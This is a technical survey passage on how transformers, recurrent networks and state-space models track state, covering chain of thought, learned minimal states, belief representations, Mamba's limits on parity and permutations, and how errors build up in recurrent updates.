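An ordinary transformer can return information to its shallow layers by writing it out as text. Each token it generates becomes part of its input, so a result from the last layer is available to the first layer at the next step. To add the list 2, 1, 0, 3, 4 modulo 5 with chain of thought, the model writes the running remainders 2, 3, 3, 1, 0. To write the fourth remainder, it needs only the remainder it has just written, 3, and the fourth number, also 3. Their sum modulo 5 is 1.

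The written remainder is an external state, and the model's whole stack of layers acts as the update rule f. The stack runs once per answer, so the total depth of the computation grows with the length of the list. The limit on fixed-depth transformers no longer applies because it concerns what a model can compute in a single pass.

Writing the state down also makes learning easier. The training text already contains the correct earlier remainders, so each new one is a separate one-step prediction, and the model can train on all of them in parallel. With aligned answers, the model cannot read the previous remainder, which is consistent with Ebrahimi and colleagues' finding that it needed much larger training sets.

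The model still has to find the right number in the list, which may be harder when lengths are mixed. If the remainders follow directly after a list of L numbers, the number needed next is always L − 1 places before the latest remainder. That distance depends on the list's length, so a rule learned for one length points to the wrong number at another. This would explain why Ebrahimi and colleagues' transformer needed more data to learn nine lengths together than to learn each one separately.

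Liu and colleagues avoided the length problem by combining written-out states with a bias towards attending to recent tokens. Like the LSTM, their transformers remained perfect on longer lists for parity and bracket matching.

Written reasoning does not help if the model fails to use it. Mozer and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Thinking to choose a number between 1 and 100 and answer guesses with "higher" or "lower". It chose 42 in its written reasoning, but when the user guessed 42, it answered "lower".

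They also object that it is wasteful to write out things people track without effort, such as how two characters in a novel are related. In modular addition, for example, a tree can add 1,024 numbers in one pass through ten layers, while writing out the running remainders takes 1,024 sequential passes, each of which adds an entry to the model's cache.

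## Do trained networks learn the minimal state?

A recurrent network's design allows it to keep more information in its hidden state than prediction requires. To find out what a trained network keeps, researchers compare the hidden vectors it produces after different histories. If the hidden state is sufficient, histories with different predictive states lead to different vectors. If it is also minimal, histories with the same predictive state lead to the same vector, or nearly so.

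### Clusters before training

In a recurrent network with small random weights, histories that end in the same symbols already have similar hidden vectors. Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková (2004) proved this in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks* for networks whose hidden units take values between 0 and 1. When the weights are small, reading a symbol multiplies the distance between any two hidden vectors by at most some number c below 1. If two histories share their last r symbols, the distance between their vectors is therefore at most

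c^r × √N

where N is the number of hidden units and √N is the greatest distance possible between two vectors. With 16 units and c = 1/2, ten shared symbols bring the vectors within 0.004 of each other, whatever came before.

An untrained network therefore resembles a Markov model that predicts from recent symbols. To see how useful this is, Tiňo and colleagues ran sequences through untrained networks, sorted the hidden vectors into as many as 300 clusters and counted which symbol followed each cluster. One dataset recorded 10,000 changes in the intensity of a chaotic laser, each coded as one of four symbols. On a scale where 0 is perfect prediction and 1 is the score for guessing evenly among the symbols, the untrained networks scored 0.17. A Markov model that looks further back in some contexts than in others scored 0.20, and fully trained networks scored 0.14.

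Grouping by recent symbols works less well when distant symbols matter. The second dataset consisted of nested strings such as 1243, in which every 1 needs a matching 3 and every 2 a matching 4, in reverse order, like brackets. The untrained networks scored 0.68 and the trained ones 0.52, against a best possible score of 0.477.

The initial grouping makes parity harder to learn. Two histories that differ only in their first bit always have opposite parity, but an untrained network brings their vectors closer together with every further bit. Training has to reverse this. Clusters in a trained network are not evidence of learning on their own, so Tiňo and colleagues recommend comparing every trained network with an untrained one.

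### From a tree to a finite automaton

van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, followed the hidden vectors of a network throughout its training on parity. The network had one recurrent layer of 100 units and trained on all sequences of up to ten bits, about 2,000 in total. It then gave correct answers for sequences of up to 10,000 bits, the longest they tried, although nothing in its training penalised a mistake on the eleventh bit.

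They converted the network into a finite automaton after each pass through the training data, as follows:

1. Run every training sequence through the network and treat each resulting hidden vector as a state.
2. Merge two states if the distance between their vectors is below 1% of the vectors' standard deviation.
3. Feed each possible next symbol to each state and record which state the network moves to.
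4. Label each state with the network's output there.

Merging identical vectors cannot change any later output, and the 1% tolerance allows for the small differences that remain in any trained network.

At the start of training, the small weights kept most vectors close together, so the automaton had only a few states and its outputs were random. It then grew into a complete tree, with a separate state for every training sequence. A tree can fit the training data perfectly, but it defines no output for sequences longer than its branches. Around the time the training error reached zero, states began to merge, and transitions that had led to new states led back to existing ones. Once every transition led to an existing state, the automaton was finite and could process a sequence of any length. The network's error on longer sequences fell suddenly, at the same time for all lengths.

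The initial tree is surprising because it means training first separates histories that it later merges. Van Rossem and Saxe trace this to sequence length. The vector for a longer sequence passes through the recurrent weights more often, so a training step moves it further. Two equivalent histories of different lengths can therefore drift apart before they come together.

### Why gradient descent merges states

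The explanation for the merging relies only on the network's output changing smoothly with its hidden vector. Suppose two histories require the same output, and the network already gets the first one right. Moving the second history's vector towards the first makes the second history's output more accurate, so gradient descent tends to pull the two vectors together. The same applies to later outputs, since every continuation of a history starts from its hidden vector. If the histories require different outputs after some continuation, merging their vectors would cause an error there, so gradient descent pushes them apart.

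van Rossem and Saxe turned this into a model of two nearby vectors that can move freely. They derived the distance d between the vectors at the end of training:

d² = A/2 + √(A²/4 + B²)

B measures how much the correct outputs for the two histories differ over all the continuations in the training data. The distance can reach zero only if B is zero, so histories that require different outputs never merge completely. A is the initial squared distance minus a term that grows with the number of continuations in the data, and the histories can merge only if A is negative.

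The model also predicts which equivalent histories will merge. Let G be the average factor by which the recurrent update shrinks distances at the start of training, which is smaller for smaller initial weights. Two histories that agree on every output merge roughly when

N × G^(n−m) > K

Here N is the number of continuations, n is the length of the shortest one, m is the length of the shorter history and K is an unknown constant that depends on the architecture. For this training set n is zero, so the left side is N/G^m. More data and smaller initial weights both make mergers easier. Longer histories also help if G is small enough. At G = 0.1, for example, adding a symbol to both histories roughly halves N but multiplies 1/G^m by ten.

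The experiments agreed with the model. All 103,460 pairs of histories that merged agreed on all future outputs. About half of all pairs have different parities, so this would not have happened if the merging had ignored parity. When van Rossem and Saxe varied the amount of data and the initial weights, every network fitted its training data, but accuracy on sequences of 100 bits jumped from 50% to 100% at a sharp boundary. The networks with 50% accuracy had memorised the training set as a tree. A recurrent architecture therefore makes the step-by-step solution available, but the data and the initial weights determine whether training finds it. This may partly explain why the recurrent models of Ebrahimi and colleagues sometimes needed millions of examples.

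Many equivalent histories never merged. Short ones were especially unlikely to, as the condition predicts, and some longer ones probably never came close enough to attract each other. The final automaton had many more than the two states that parity requires. Van Rossem and Saxe then used a standard algorithm to merge all states with the same outputs after every continuation, which left exactly the two-state parity machine. The network's hidden state was therefore sufficient at every length they tested, but it was not minimal, because once the outputs are right, no error remains to push the remaining duplicates together.

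They found the same pattern for randomly generated automata with up to seven states and for a different activation function. In a small transformer trained on subtraction modulo 96, the hidden vectors did not merge, although the attention patterns did. Merging would also matter less in a transformer, because it can still attend to earlier inputs.

### Belief states in transformers

Tracking parity needs only two exact states, while a belief state can vary continuously. Researchers usually study belief states with hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit symbols with probabilities that depend on the current state.

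When a source has three hidden states, a belief about the current state consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so it is a point in a triangle. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) trained a transformer only to predict the next symbol from such a source, called Mess3, whose possible beliefs form a fractal in the triangle. A linear map from the activations after the transformer's last layer to the triangle reproduced the fractal closely.

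The number of dimensions a belief needs can grow quickly with the number of sources. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, ran five sources in parallel, each with three hidden dimensions, and combined their five symbols into one of 432 tokens. Nothing in the tokens showed that there were five sources. A belief over all combinations of hidden states takes 3^5 − 1 = 242 numbers. Because the sources are independent, a separate belief about each one is also enough, and that takes 5 × 2 = 10 numbers.

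The transformer was large enough to represent either version, and it learned the smaller one. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in its activations, whereas the full belief would need 135. The five beliefs also lay in nearly perpendicular directions. The two versions contain the same information, because the ten numbers in the smaller one determine the 242 in the larger one, so neither is closer to being a minimal statistic.

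Shai and colleagues then broke the independence of the five sources by replacing some tokens with random ones. An observer who sees an unlikely token cannot tell whether it is noise, and this uncertainty links the beliefs about all five sources, so ten numbers are no longer enough for the best forecast. The transformers still settled into about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, even when half of the tokens were noise. They added dimensions only later, and when there was little noise they kept the factored form throughout training. So at least early in training, their summary was smaller than a sufficient one.

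Simple recurrent networks and LSTMs gave partly similar results. Their activations always fitted the factored version better than the full one, but the match with ten dimensions was close only in the smaller networks. The separation may be less clean in large pretrained language models. *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026) reports that these models represent independently changing variables in overlapping, non-perpendicular subspaces.

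The five-source experiment is also a limited test of sufficiency, because it could not show whether a transformer retains information that matters only later. Each source's belief corresponded exactly to the forecast for its next symbol, so a model that predicted the next token perfectly had to have the whole belief available.

### What it means to decode a belief

Most of this evidence comes from linear probes, like those that Li and colleagues used on permutations. The belief is sufficient for prediction, so if a probe recovers it exactly, the activations are sufficient too. This is not evidence of minimality, since a network that stored the belief together with the entire history would pass the same test. A failed probe is also hard to interpret, since the activations may encode the belief in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

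A test of minimality instead checks whether the activations vary when the belief does not. The automaton extraction above does this by measuring distances between the activations for equivalent histories. Counting dimensions is a weaker test. If 11 dimensions account for 95% of the variance, the remaining dimensions account for only 5%, but that 5% could still distinguish many histories.

A probe can succeed even on an untrained network. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained two-layer transformers on hidden Markov models with four hidden states and six symbols. The symbols gave strong, moderate or weak evidence about the hidden state, depending on the version of the source. Linear probes of the trained transformers explained 93%, 85% and 78% of the variance in the true belief, respectively. But probes of untrained transformers recovered the belief about as accurately,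 and a probe that saw only the last four symbols did better than either. Beliefs about these sources depend mostly on recent symbols, and even random weights probably produce activations that mix those symbols in a way a linear probe can decode.

Abdullah X therefore added a test of whether the transformer uses the information, which involved sorting the activations into four clusters and replacing the activation in one sequence with an activation from another. When the evidence was strong, a replacement from the same cluster changed the model's forecast by 0.009 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and one from a different cluster changed it by 0.236. When the evidence was moderate, the changes were 0.007 and 0.080. This bears directly on minimality because differences within a cluster had little effect on the output, while differences between clusters had a large one.

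The difference nearly vanished with weak evidence. Abdullah X takes this as a sign that the transformers had no discrete states to find there, but the training procedure offers a simpler explanation. In the weak-evidence version, knowing the hidden state exactly would improve the forecast by only about 0.019 nats per symbol. Training stopped once a model came within 0.02 nats of the best possible forecast, so a model that had learned only how common each symbol is would have met the stopping criterion.

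Testing a network on cases left out of its training is another way to rule out an accidental success. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, did this with 45 transformers of only 4,051 weights each. The sequences consist of groups of three symbols in random order. One symbol represents a cause and the other two its effects, and each has the value plus or minus. An effect matches its cause with probability 70%, 80% or 90%, depending on which of three sets of symbols the group uses.

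The predictive state within a group consists of which symbols have appeared and the log-odds of the cause, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the cause is positive to the probability that it is negative. The log-odds from independent pieces of evidence add up. At 90%, one positive effect contributes ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2. Two positive effects give 4.4, or a probability of about 98.8% that the cause is positive, while a positive and a negative effect cancel and leave 50%.

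For one set of symbols, the transformers had no chance to learn what the cause would be after both effects. Their forecasts here were about ten times further from the exact probabilities than their average forecast, but much closer than a random baseline's. The transformers must have transferred the rule for combining evidence from the other two sets. Mohammadpour and Franke found a belief about the cause in the activations, and when they altered it, the forecasts changed as Bayes' rule predicts.

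Once the cause has appeared, the effect seen earlier does not help predict the other effect. Its value changed the transformers' forecasts by no more than their usual error. A minimal state would produce this result, but the activations could still contain the value even if it did not affect the forecasts.

### Beliefs in recurrent networks

Recurrent networks can also approximate beliefs, even with a linear update, which cannot rescale the probabilities at each step. In *Linear Recurrent Networks Approximate Optimal Filtering in Hidden Markov Models* (2025), networks with a linear update and a softmax output predicted almost as well as the exact method. The networks also learned low-dimensional representations of the hidden-state probabilities, although their training never included them.

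A recurrent network that generates a source's output does not need one distinct internal state for each hidden state. Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, trained networks to turn random noise into sequences with the same statistics as a hidden Markov model. The hidden vector always settled at a single point without noise, but with noise it moved around a loop, lingering in a few slow regions with different output probabilities and passing quickly between them. As the number of hidden states in a chain rose from two to five, the networks formed no additional slow regions, but varied the output probabilities more finely along the loop. The result concerns generation only, because these networks generate their own outputs and don't have to infer anything from observed symbols.

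The training objective also affects which distinctions a minimal state has to keep. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) studied agents that learn by reward and see only part of their surroundings. In one task, the agent sees a sign at the start of a 50-step corridor and must remember it to know whether to turn up or down at the far end. Lambrechts and colleagues trained five kinds of recurrent network to estimate the future reward of each action, then used another neural network to estimate how much information the hidden state carried about the belief.

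The information and the rewards both increased during training. An agent that follows the best strategy can be in any of 102 situations with equal probability, so a complete belief contains log₂ 102 ≈ 6.67 bits. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits, and no network with less than 5 bits earned the maximum reward.

Lambrechts and colleagues next added variables that drifted at random and had no effect on the reward, and gave the agent noisy observations of them at every step. During training, the hidden state's information about the position and the sign increased, while its information about the irrelevant variables decreased. With four irrelevant variables, however, the hidden state still carried more information about them than about the relevant parts of the belief, because there was much more to know about them.

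A network trained to predict its next observation would have had to track the drifting variables, because they determine part of that observation. A reward-seeking agent's minimal state omits them. Language models are trained mainly on prediction, which requires them to keep every detail that affects later text, even if no user will ever ask about it.

### Do models use the state on new tasks?

Vafa and colleagues test whether a trained model tends to rely on the true state when it learns a new task, rather than examining its activations. In their inductive bias probe, they start with a model trained on next-token prediction. They assign a random label, 0 or 1, to each state of the underlying system and train the model further on 100 labelled examples. They then record the model's predictions for other inputs, and repeat the procedure with 100 different sets of labels.

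They use two measures:

- **Respecting state** is how consistently the model gives the same label to two inputs that lead to the same state.
- **Distinguishing state** is how far the model's labels for inputs in different states are independent of each other, as random labels should be.

On both scales, 1 is perfect and 0 is what an uninformative model would score. The first measure corresponds to minimality, since a model that treats equivalent histories differently makes distinctions that the state does not require. The second corresponds to sufficiency, since a model that treats different states as the same loses information about the state. Neither score means much alone, because a model that gives every input the same label scores perfectly on the first, and one that labels inputs haphazardly scores well on the second.

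They applied the probe to two systems with a finite number of states. In the lattice task, a marker moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of five positions, and the state is its position. In the board game Othello, the input is a list of moves and the state is the board. The table gives each model's scores after training on next-token prediction and, in brackets, the same architecture's scores without that training.

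| Architecture | Lattice: respects state | Lattice: distinguishes state | Othello: respects state | Othello: distinguishes state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 0.57 (0.35) | 0.80 (0.75) | 0.63 (0.23) | 0.80 (0.99) |
| LSTM | 0.78 (0.46) | 0.92 (0.72) | 0.56 (0.44) | 0.61 (0.68) |
| Transformer | 0.48 (0.27) | 0.68 (0.74) | 0.70 (0.71) | 0.62 (0.84) |
| Mamba | 0.57 (0.26) | 0.87 (0.77) | 0.68 (0.30) | 0.73 (0.93) |
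| Mamba-2 | 0.62 (0.24) | 0.86 (0.79) | 0.65 (0.47) | 0.69 (0.90) |

On the lattice, the LSTM scored highest on both measures and the transformer lowest. This fits the step-by-step state-update bias, because tracking the marker means adding or subtracting one at each step. But in Othello, the transformer respected state best and the LSTM worst. A move in Othello can flip whole lines of pieces, so the update is much more complicated than moving the marker one step.

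The scores were related to how well the models learned other tasks. Vafa and colleagues trained the models to report which player had more pieces on the Othello board, and accuracy ranged from 79% for the simple recurrent network to 97% for Mamba-2, with the LSTM at 90% and the transformer at 96%. A recurrent state therefore did not guarantee an advantage here either.

### Orbits without Newton's laws

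The orbit experiment used only a transformer, with 109 million weights. The model trained on ten million simulated solar systems, each written as a sequence of planet positions, and learned to predict the next position almost perfectly. The state here consists of the planets' masses and their relative positions and velocities. When Vafa and colleagues trained the model further on simple functions of the state, it gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones, so it did poorly on both criteria.

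They also trained it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, then searched for the formula that best described its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The search produced a different, meaningless formula for each of five samples of solar systems. The same search recovered Newton's law every time when applied to the answers of a simple method with access to the true state.

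Force is an imperfect test of whether a model has learned the minimal state, because force depends on the planet's mass. A planet is so light compared with its sun that its mass barely affects its path, so a perfect predictor of positions does not need to represent the mass. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the model two force values for each new orbit. The masses do not change along an orbit, so the model only had to work out how force varies with distance. It still failed, and so did a second model trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses.

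### Legal moves instead of boards

The models trained on next-token prediction seem to have learned something closer to the set of legal next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained a Mamba model to reconstruct Othello boards, many of its boards were wrong but allowed exactly the same moves as the true ones. They also split the distinguishing-state score by whether the two boards being compared had the same legal moves. The five architectures scored between 0.46 and 0.55 on different boards with the same legal moves, and between 0.61 and 0.80 on boards with different legal moves. The gap on the lattice was smaller but in the same direction, also for every architecture.

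Predicting the next token can require less information than predicting the whole future. The middle three positions on the lattice allow the same three moves, so a summary of the currently legal moves has only three values. That summary leaves out the marker's distance from the wall, which determines which moves will be legal later.

Judging by their moves, the models seem to retain more information than the probe reveals. In Othello, every architecture's most probable next move was legal at least 99% of the time. (The figure for the lattice was 100%, but staying put is always legal there, so a model could get a perfect score without tracking the position.) A piece that has no effect on the legal moves now can affect them several turns later, so a recurrent network that keeps choosing legal moves must carry much of the board in its hidden state, even if it does not rely on the full board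 when it learns a new task from 100 examples.

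## Which recurrent updates keep working on longer sequences?

A recurrent model can fail on long sequences because its update cannot represent the task's transitions, or because small errors in the hidden state build up until it confuses one state with another. Ebrahimi and colleagues' twice-length test is too short to reveal many of these failures, so much of the evidence below comes from longer lists.

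### Why Mamba cannot compute parity

Mamba's transition matrix is diagonal, so the update treats each number in the state separately. It multiplies the number by a factor that depends on the input and then adds something:

h_i ← a_i(x) × h_i + b_i(x)

Mamba multiplies each number in its state by a factor that is the exponential of a number that is never positive, so the factor always lies between 0 and 1. Mamba can therefore keep, shrink or overwrite a stored number, but it cannot reverse its sign.

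The easiest way to track parity is to flip a sign. The state is a single number that starts at 1. Each 1 in the list multiplies the state by −1, and each 0 multiplies it by 1. For the list 1, 1, 0, 1, the state becomes −1, 1, 1, −1, and the final −1 means the number of 1s is odd.

Riccardo Grazzi and colleagues proved in 2025 that a linear recurrent model needs something like this factor of −1 to compute parity. In Chung and colleagues' summary, parity requires an eigenvalue that is not a positive number or zero. An eigenvalue is a factor by which a matrix multiplies a particular direction, and the eigenvalues of a diagonal matrix are its diagonal entries. Grazzi and colleagues' repair for Mamba, called Negative Mamba, replaces each factor a with 2a − 1, which widens the range to between −1 and 1. In *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (2026), Shakerinava, Khavari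 and colleagues trained both versions on lists of up to 60 bits. The original failed on longer lists, while Negative Mamba was still accurate at 1,000 bits.

Tracking sums modulo 3 needs a factor that first returns the state to its starting point after three steps. A rotation by 120° does this, but multiplying by 1 or −1 does not. If each input x rotates the state by 120° × x, the list 1, 2, 1 takes it to 120°, 360° and 480°, which are the positions for remainders 1, 0 and 1. A rotation needs either one complex number or two real ones. Grazzi and colleagues proved that counting modulo m requires complex eigenvalues unless m is a power of two.

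Moduli that are powers of two are an exception because sign flips can be stacked across layers. To count modulo 4, one layer stores the last binary digit of the count, and a second layer flips its sign whenever that digit carries over. In Shakerinava and colleagues' experiments, a two-layer Negative Mamba learned a task that combines parity with counting modulo 4 and remained accurate up to length 360, while a one-layer version failed.

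### When the order of the inputs matters

Rearranging objects is harder because the order of the swaps matters. Swapping the first two letters of ABC and then the last two gives BCA, but doing the swaps in the opposite order gives CAB. A diagonal update without the added term b reaches the same state either way, because a product of numbers is the same in any order.

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) showed in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that the most common state-space models have much the same limits in tracking states as transformers, though many researchers had expected them to do better because they are recurrent. Merrill and colleagues wrote the state as a sum over all past inputs, each multiplied by every later transition matrix. In S4, which predates Mamba, the matrix is the same at every step, so the product is a power of one matrix. In Mamba, the product is a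 set of products of ordinary numbers. TC0 circuits can compute both, so if TC0 and NC1 differ, neither model can compose permutations of five objects at every length with a fixed number of layers.

The limit also applies to chess if the notation gives only each move's starting and ending squares. Merrill and colleagues built a board on which a fixed series of 12 moves swaps two pieces and leaves everything else in place. Tracking the game then requires composing permutations.

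In one set of experiments, when the order of the items in a list mattered, transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the lists got longer. A simple recurrent network needed only one layer at every length, as did a version of S4 whose full matrix depended on the input. S4 and Mamba never needed more layers than transformers, but their recurrent state gave them at most a modest advantage.

Shakerinava and colleagues found the exact limit for diagonal updates, without assuming anything about circuit classes. They proved that one diagonal layer of finite precision can track reversible operations only if their order never matters. The difficulty is the added term b, which can make order matter, for example by overwriting an old value. Their argument has three steps:

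1. A number in the state that shrinks, grows or drifts under some input is useless for tracking reversible operations, and the model could do without it. The remaining numbers only rotate.
2. If two inputs rotate a number about different centres, some combination of inputs shifts it by a fixed amount. For example, a half turn about 0 sends h to −h, and a half turn about 1 then sends −h to h + 2. Repeating the pair 1,000 times moves the number by 2,000, and it never stops growing.
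3. All the rotations must therefore share a centre, and rotations about the same centre give the same result in any order.

A second layer can help because its rotations can depend on the first layer's state. For three objects, the two layers can use the flip-and-rotation method described earlier for transformers, storing a sign that starts at +1 and an angle that starts at 0°. Swapping the first two objects flips the sign. Swapping the last two also flips the sign, then turns the angle by 120°, forwards if the new sign is positive and backwards if it is negative. Swapping the first two and then the last two gives (−1, 0°) and then (+1, 120°). The opposite order gives (−1, −120°) and then (+1, −120°), so the two arrangements have different states.

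In general, k diagonal layers can track exactly those groups that break down into a chain of k parts, where the order of operations within each part does not matter. The group of permutations of five objects has no such chain, so no number of diagonal layers can track it.

Training did not always find a solution that the model could represent. Shakerinava and colleagues trained two-layer diagonal models on permutations of three objects, and none stayed accurate at length 100, while a simple nonlinear recurrent network was accurate at length 1,000. When they started one diagonal model near the hand-built solution, it learned the task and worked on lists at least four times as long as those in training.

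### A full matrix for each input

The most general linear fix is the dense model described earlier, in which each input selects a full matrix. *Revisiting Bi-Linear State Transitions in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ebrahimi and Memisevic, 2025) proves that this update can simulate any finite automaton. As with modular addition, a single 1 in the hidden vector marks the current state. Each column of the matrix corresponds to a current state and has a 1 in the row of the next state.

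For example, take a lamp with a toggle button and an off button, and write (1, 0) for off and (0, 1) for on. The matrices are:

- Toggle: rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), which exchange the two entries.
- Off: rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), which move everything into the first entry.

Pressing toggle and then off leaves the lamp off, while pressing off and then toggle leaves it on. The model gets both right because matrix multiplication depends on order.

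Ebrahimi and Memisevic trained this model to give only the final answer for lists of two to ten inputs, then tested it on lists of 500. It was perfect on sums modulo numbers up to 50 and on randomly generated automata with up to 50 states. A two-layer Mamba was perfect on the sums at the training lengths but no better than guessing at length 500. An LSTM was also no better than guessing at that length on sums modulo 25, so a nonlinear update doesn't guarantee success when the training lists are this short.

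The update has no added term b by design. Without it, doubling the state doubles every later state and does not change which answer scores highest, so a program can rescale the state whenever it gets too large or too small. In a smaller model restricted to rotations, adding such terms usually reduced accuracy on long sums to chance.

A network of this kind can learn parity with little or no training of its recurrent weights. Ebrahimi and Memisevic froze random diagonal weights and trained only the output layer. After training on two examples of length 10, the network got every 400-bit list they tested right. If the random factors are equally likely to be positive or negative, about one entry in four has a positive factor for 0 and a negative factor for 1, so its sign gives the parity.

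The disadvantage is that the model needs many weights and multiplications. It has 256³ (16.8 million) weights because its state and each input vector have 256 numbers. Merging two neighbouring steps for parallel training takes about as many multiplications, compared with 256 for a diagonal model. *Flash PD-SSM* (2026) describes the computational demands of full matrices as prohibitive and favours sparse, structured ones. Ebrahimi and Memisevic reduced the number of weights by building every matrix from a shared set of simple components. They needed 2,048 components, or about 1.6 million weights, to model a 50-state automaton perfectly at length 500.

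### How small errors build up

Even a model that represents every transition makes small errors, since its learned weights are never exact. Chung and colleagues proved that a linear update cannot remove the errors that matter. Take a series of inputs that returns every state to itself, such as 2 and then 3 for sums modulo 5. Linear steps combine into a single step, h → Ah + b. If the model tracks the states exactly and represents state g by the vector c_g, then

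A c_g + b = c_g

for every state. Subtracting the equation for another state g′ gives

A (c_g − c_g′) = c_g − c_g′

So A leaves the difference between any two states unchanged. An error that pushes the hidden vector from one state towards another is a multiple of their difference, so A preserves it too. A linear update can shrink such an error only if it also moves the states closer together.

In the parity example, a state that should be 1 but has become 1.1 flips between 1.1 and −1.1, so the error of 0.1 stays. A nonlinear update can shrink the error. Suppose the state becomes tanh(2h) after a zero and −tanh(2h) after a one, where tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. The two states then settle at about 0.96 and −0.96. If an error lowers the first state to 0.70, three zeros in a row raise it to 0.89, 0.94 and 0.955. Near the resting points, each step cuts an error to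 about a sixth, while the two states stay apart. Chung and colleagues call such an update state-dependent, because how much it stretches or shrinks an error depends on the current state.

Without correction, errors that point in the same direction add up. If two states are 2 apart and every round trip adds an error of 0.005, the hidden vector reaches the midpoint after 200 round trips. Chung and colleagues measured the ratio of the scatter among vectors for the same state to the smallest gap between states. In 107 runs on permutations of three objects, the step at which this ratio reached one half correlated with the longest list the model could handle (r = 0.87). Models typically failed when the scatter was about as large as the gap.

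They also added noise to the state at step 20 and followed its effect. A tanh network had shrunk the disturbance to about five millionths of its original size by step 1,000. In a network whose gates depended only on the input, which makes the update linear in the state, the disturbance had grown by a factor of 400 billion by step 500. This second network still tracked the permutations because the gaps between states had grown too.

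The table gives the longest lists on which accuracy was at least 90%, first for one layer and then for two. Training lists had up to 60 inputs, and the longest test list had 1,000. "Fails" means the model did not learn the task even at the training lengths.

| Model | Update | Parity | Modulo 6 | Permutations of three objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | Linear | fails / 60 | fails / 60 | fails / fails |
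| Mamba-3 | Linear | 200 / 300 | 100 / 100 | fails / 60 |
| Negative Mamba | Linear | 1,000 / 1,000 | 100 / 200 | 100 / 200 |
| Gated DeltaNet | Linear | 1,000 / 1,000 | fails / 100 | fails / 200 |
| Gated DeltaProduct | Linear | 1,000 / 1,000 | 400 / 200 | 400 / 200 |
| Input-gated network | Linear | 1,000 / 700 | 300 / 400 | 500 / 1,000 |
| tanh network | Nonlinear | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
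| State-gated network | Nonlinear | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |

Each entry is the best of 81 runs, which favours models with erratic results. The two-layer input-gated network reached 1,000 on permutations in its best run but averaged 467 over three seeds. Both nonlinear networks reached 1,000 with every seed.

Parity is a poor test of error correction because its two states can be as far apart as possible. If m states are evenly spaced around a circle, an error of 180°/m reaches the boundary with a neighbouring state. That is 90° for parity, 30° for sums modulo 6 and only 3.6° for sums modulo 50.

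The type of nonlinearity also matters. Chung and colleagues tried several nonlinearities in the same one-layer network on permutations of three objects. Functions that act on single entries or pairs of entries, such as tanh or the maximum, all reached length 1,000. Rescaling the whole vector to a standard size failed, probably because it shrinks every direction by nearly the same factor and so cannot single out the errors.

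The proof also covers the model in which each input selects a full matrix, although that model was perfect at length 500 in Ebrahimi and Memisevic's tests. The results are compatible because the proof shows that such a model cannot correct errors, but not how fast errors appear, and multiplying by exact zeros and ones creates none. The proof also applies only to inputs that return every state to itself. The off button sends both lamp states to the same vector, which erases any error along the line between them. Tasks with frequent resets should therefore be easier for linear models than long lists of permutations, which contain no resets.

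### A preference for recent inputs

Training also adds a bias. In *Implicit Bias of Linear RNNs*, Emami, Sahraee-Ardakan and colleagues (2021) studied the simplest linear recurrent network, whose transition matrix W is the same at every step. The random starting weights must be small to keep the state from growing without bound, so an input's influence fades geometrically with its age, as in the untrained networks of Tiňo and colleagues.

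Emami and colleagues proved that gradient descent preserves this pattern when the network is very wide. Training the network is then equivalent to training a weighted sum of past inputs, with a separate learning speed for each lag. With the starting weights from their experiments, the speed at lag j is proportional to

j × 0.3^(j−1) + 2 × 0.3^j

This gives 1.6 at lag 1 and about 0.0002 at lag 10. For the same error signal, the weight on an input from ten steps ago therefore changes over 7,000 times more slowly than the weight on the previous input. Even a network wide enough to represent a long delay will not learn it in a reasonable number of training steps.

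A bias toward recent inputs can still be useful when data are scarce. Emami and colleagues predicted a monkey's reaching movements from the activity of 52 neurons. With 4.5 minutes of recordings, the recurrent network explained 60% and 43% of the variance in the two directions of movement, compared with 59% and 39% for an ordinary weighted sum without the bias. With all 51 minutes, the ordinary sum was slightly better in both directions because there were enough data for it to learn longer dependencies.

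The theorem doesn't cover models in which the input selects the matrix, and designers can change the starting weights. Merrill and colleagues, for example, initialized their transition matrices close to the identity, which leaves the state unchanged, so that old information would persist from the start of training.

### Recurrence over tokens and over depth

In Chung and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary transformer learned parity and sums modulo 6 up to length 60 but failed at length 100. It did not learn permutations of three objects at all. Researchers have added recurrence to transformers in two ways that are easy to confuse.

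Recurrence over tokens passes the result at one token on to the next, as in an LSTM. After 100 tokens, information from the first has been through the recurrent layers 100 times. Recurrence over depth runs the same layers repeatedly over the whole sequence, so ten repetitions are equivalent to a transformer ten times as deep with shared weights. Recurrence over depth allows parallel training across tokens, but the number of repetitions limits the number of successive updates. Removing that limit requires sequential processing during training, as Mozer and colleagues point out.

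The *Recurrent Looped Transformer* is recurrent over tokens. Its first layers form an ordinary transformer, and its last layers combine that transformer's output at each token with the final result from the previous token. Eight-layer versions were trained to track the arrangement of five objects through 32 operations, each a single swap or no change, and tested on 256 operations. The version with four recurrent layers gave the correct final arrangement 97.3% of the time. An ordinary eight-layer transformer was correct 0.85% of the time, about the same as guessing among the 120 possible arrangements. At 512 operations, the recurrent model's accuracy was 56% and varied widely between seeds.

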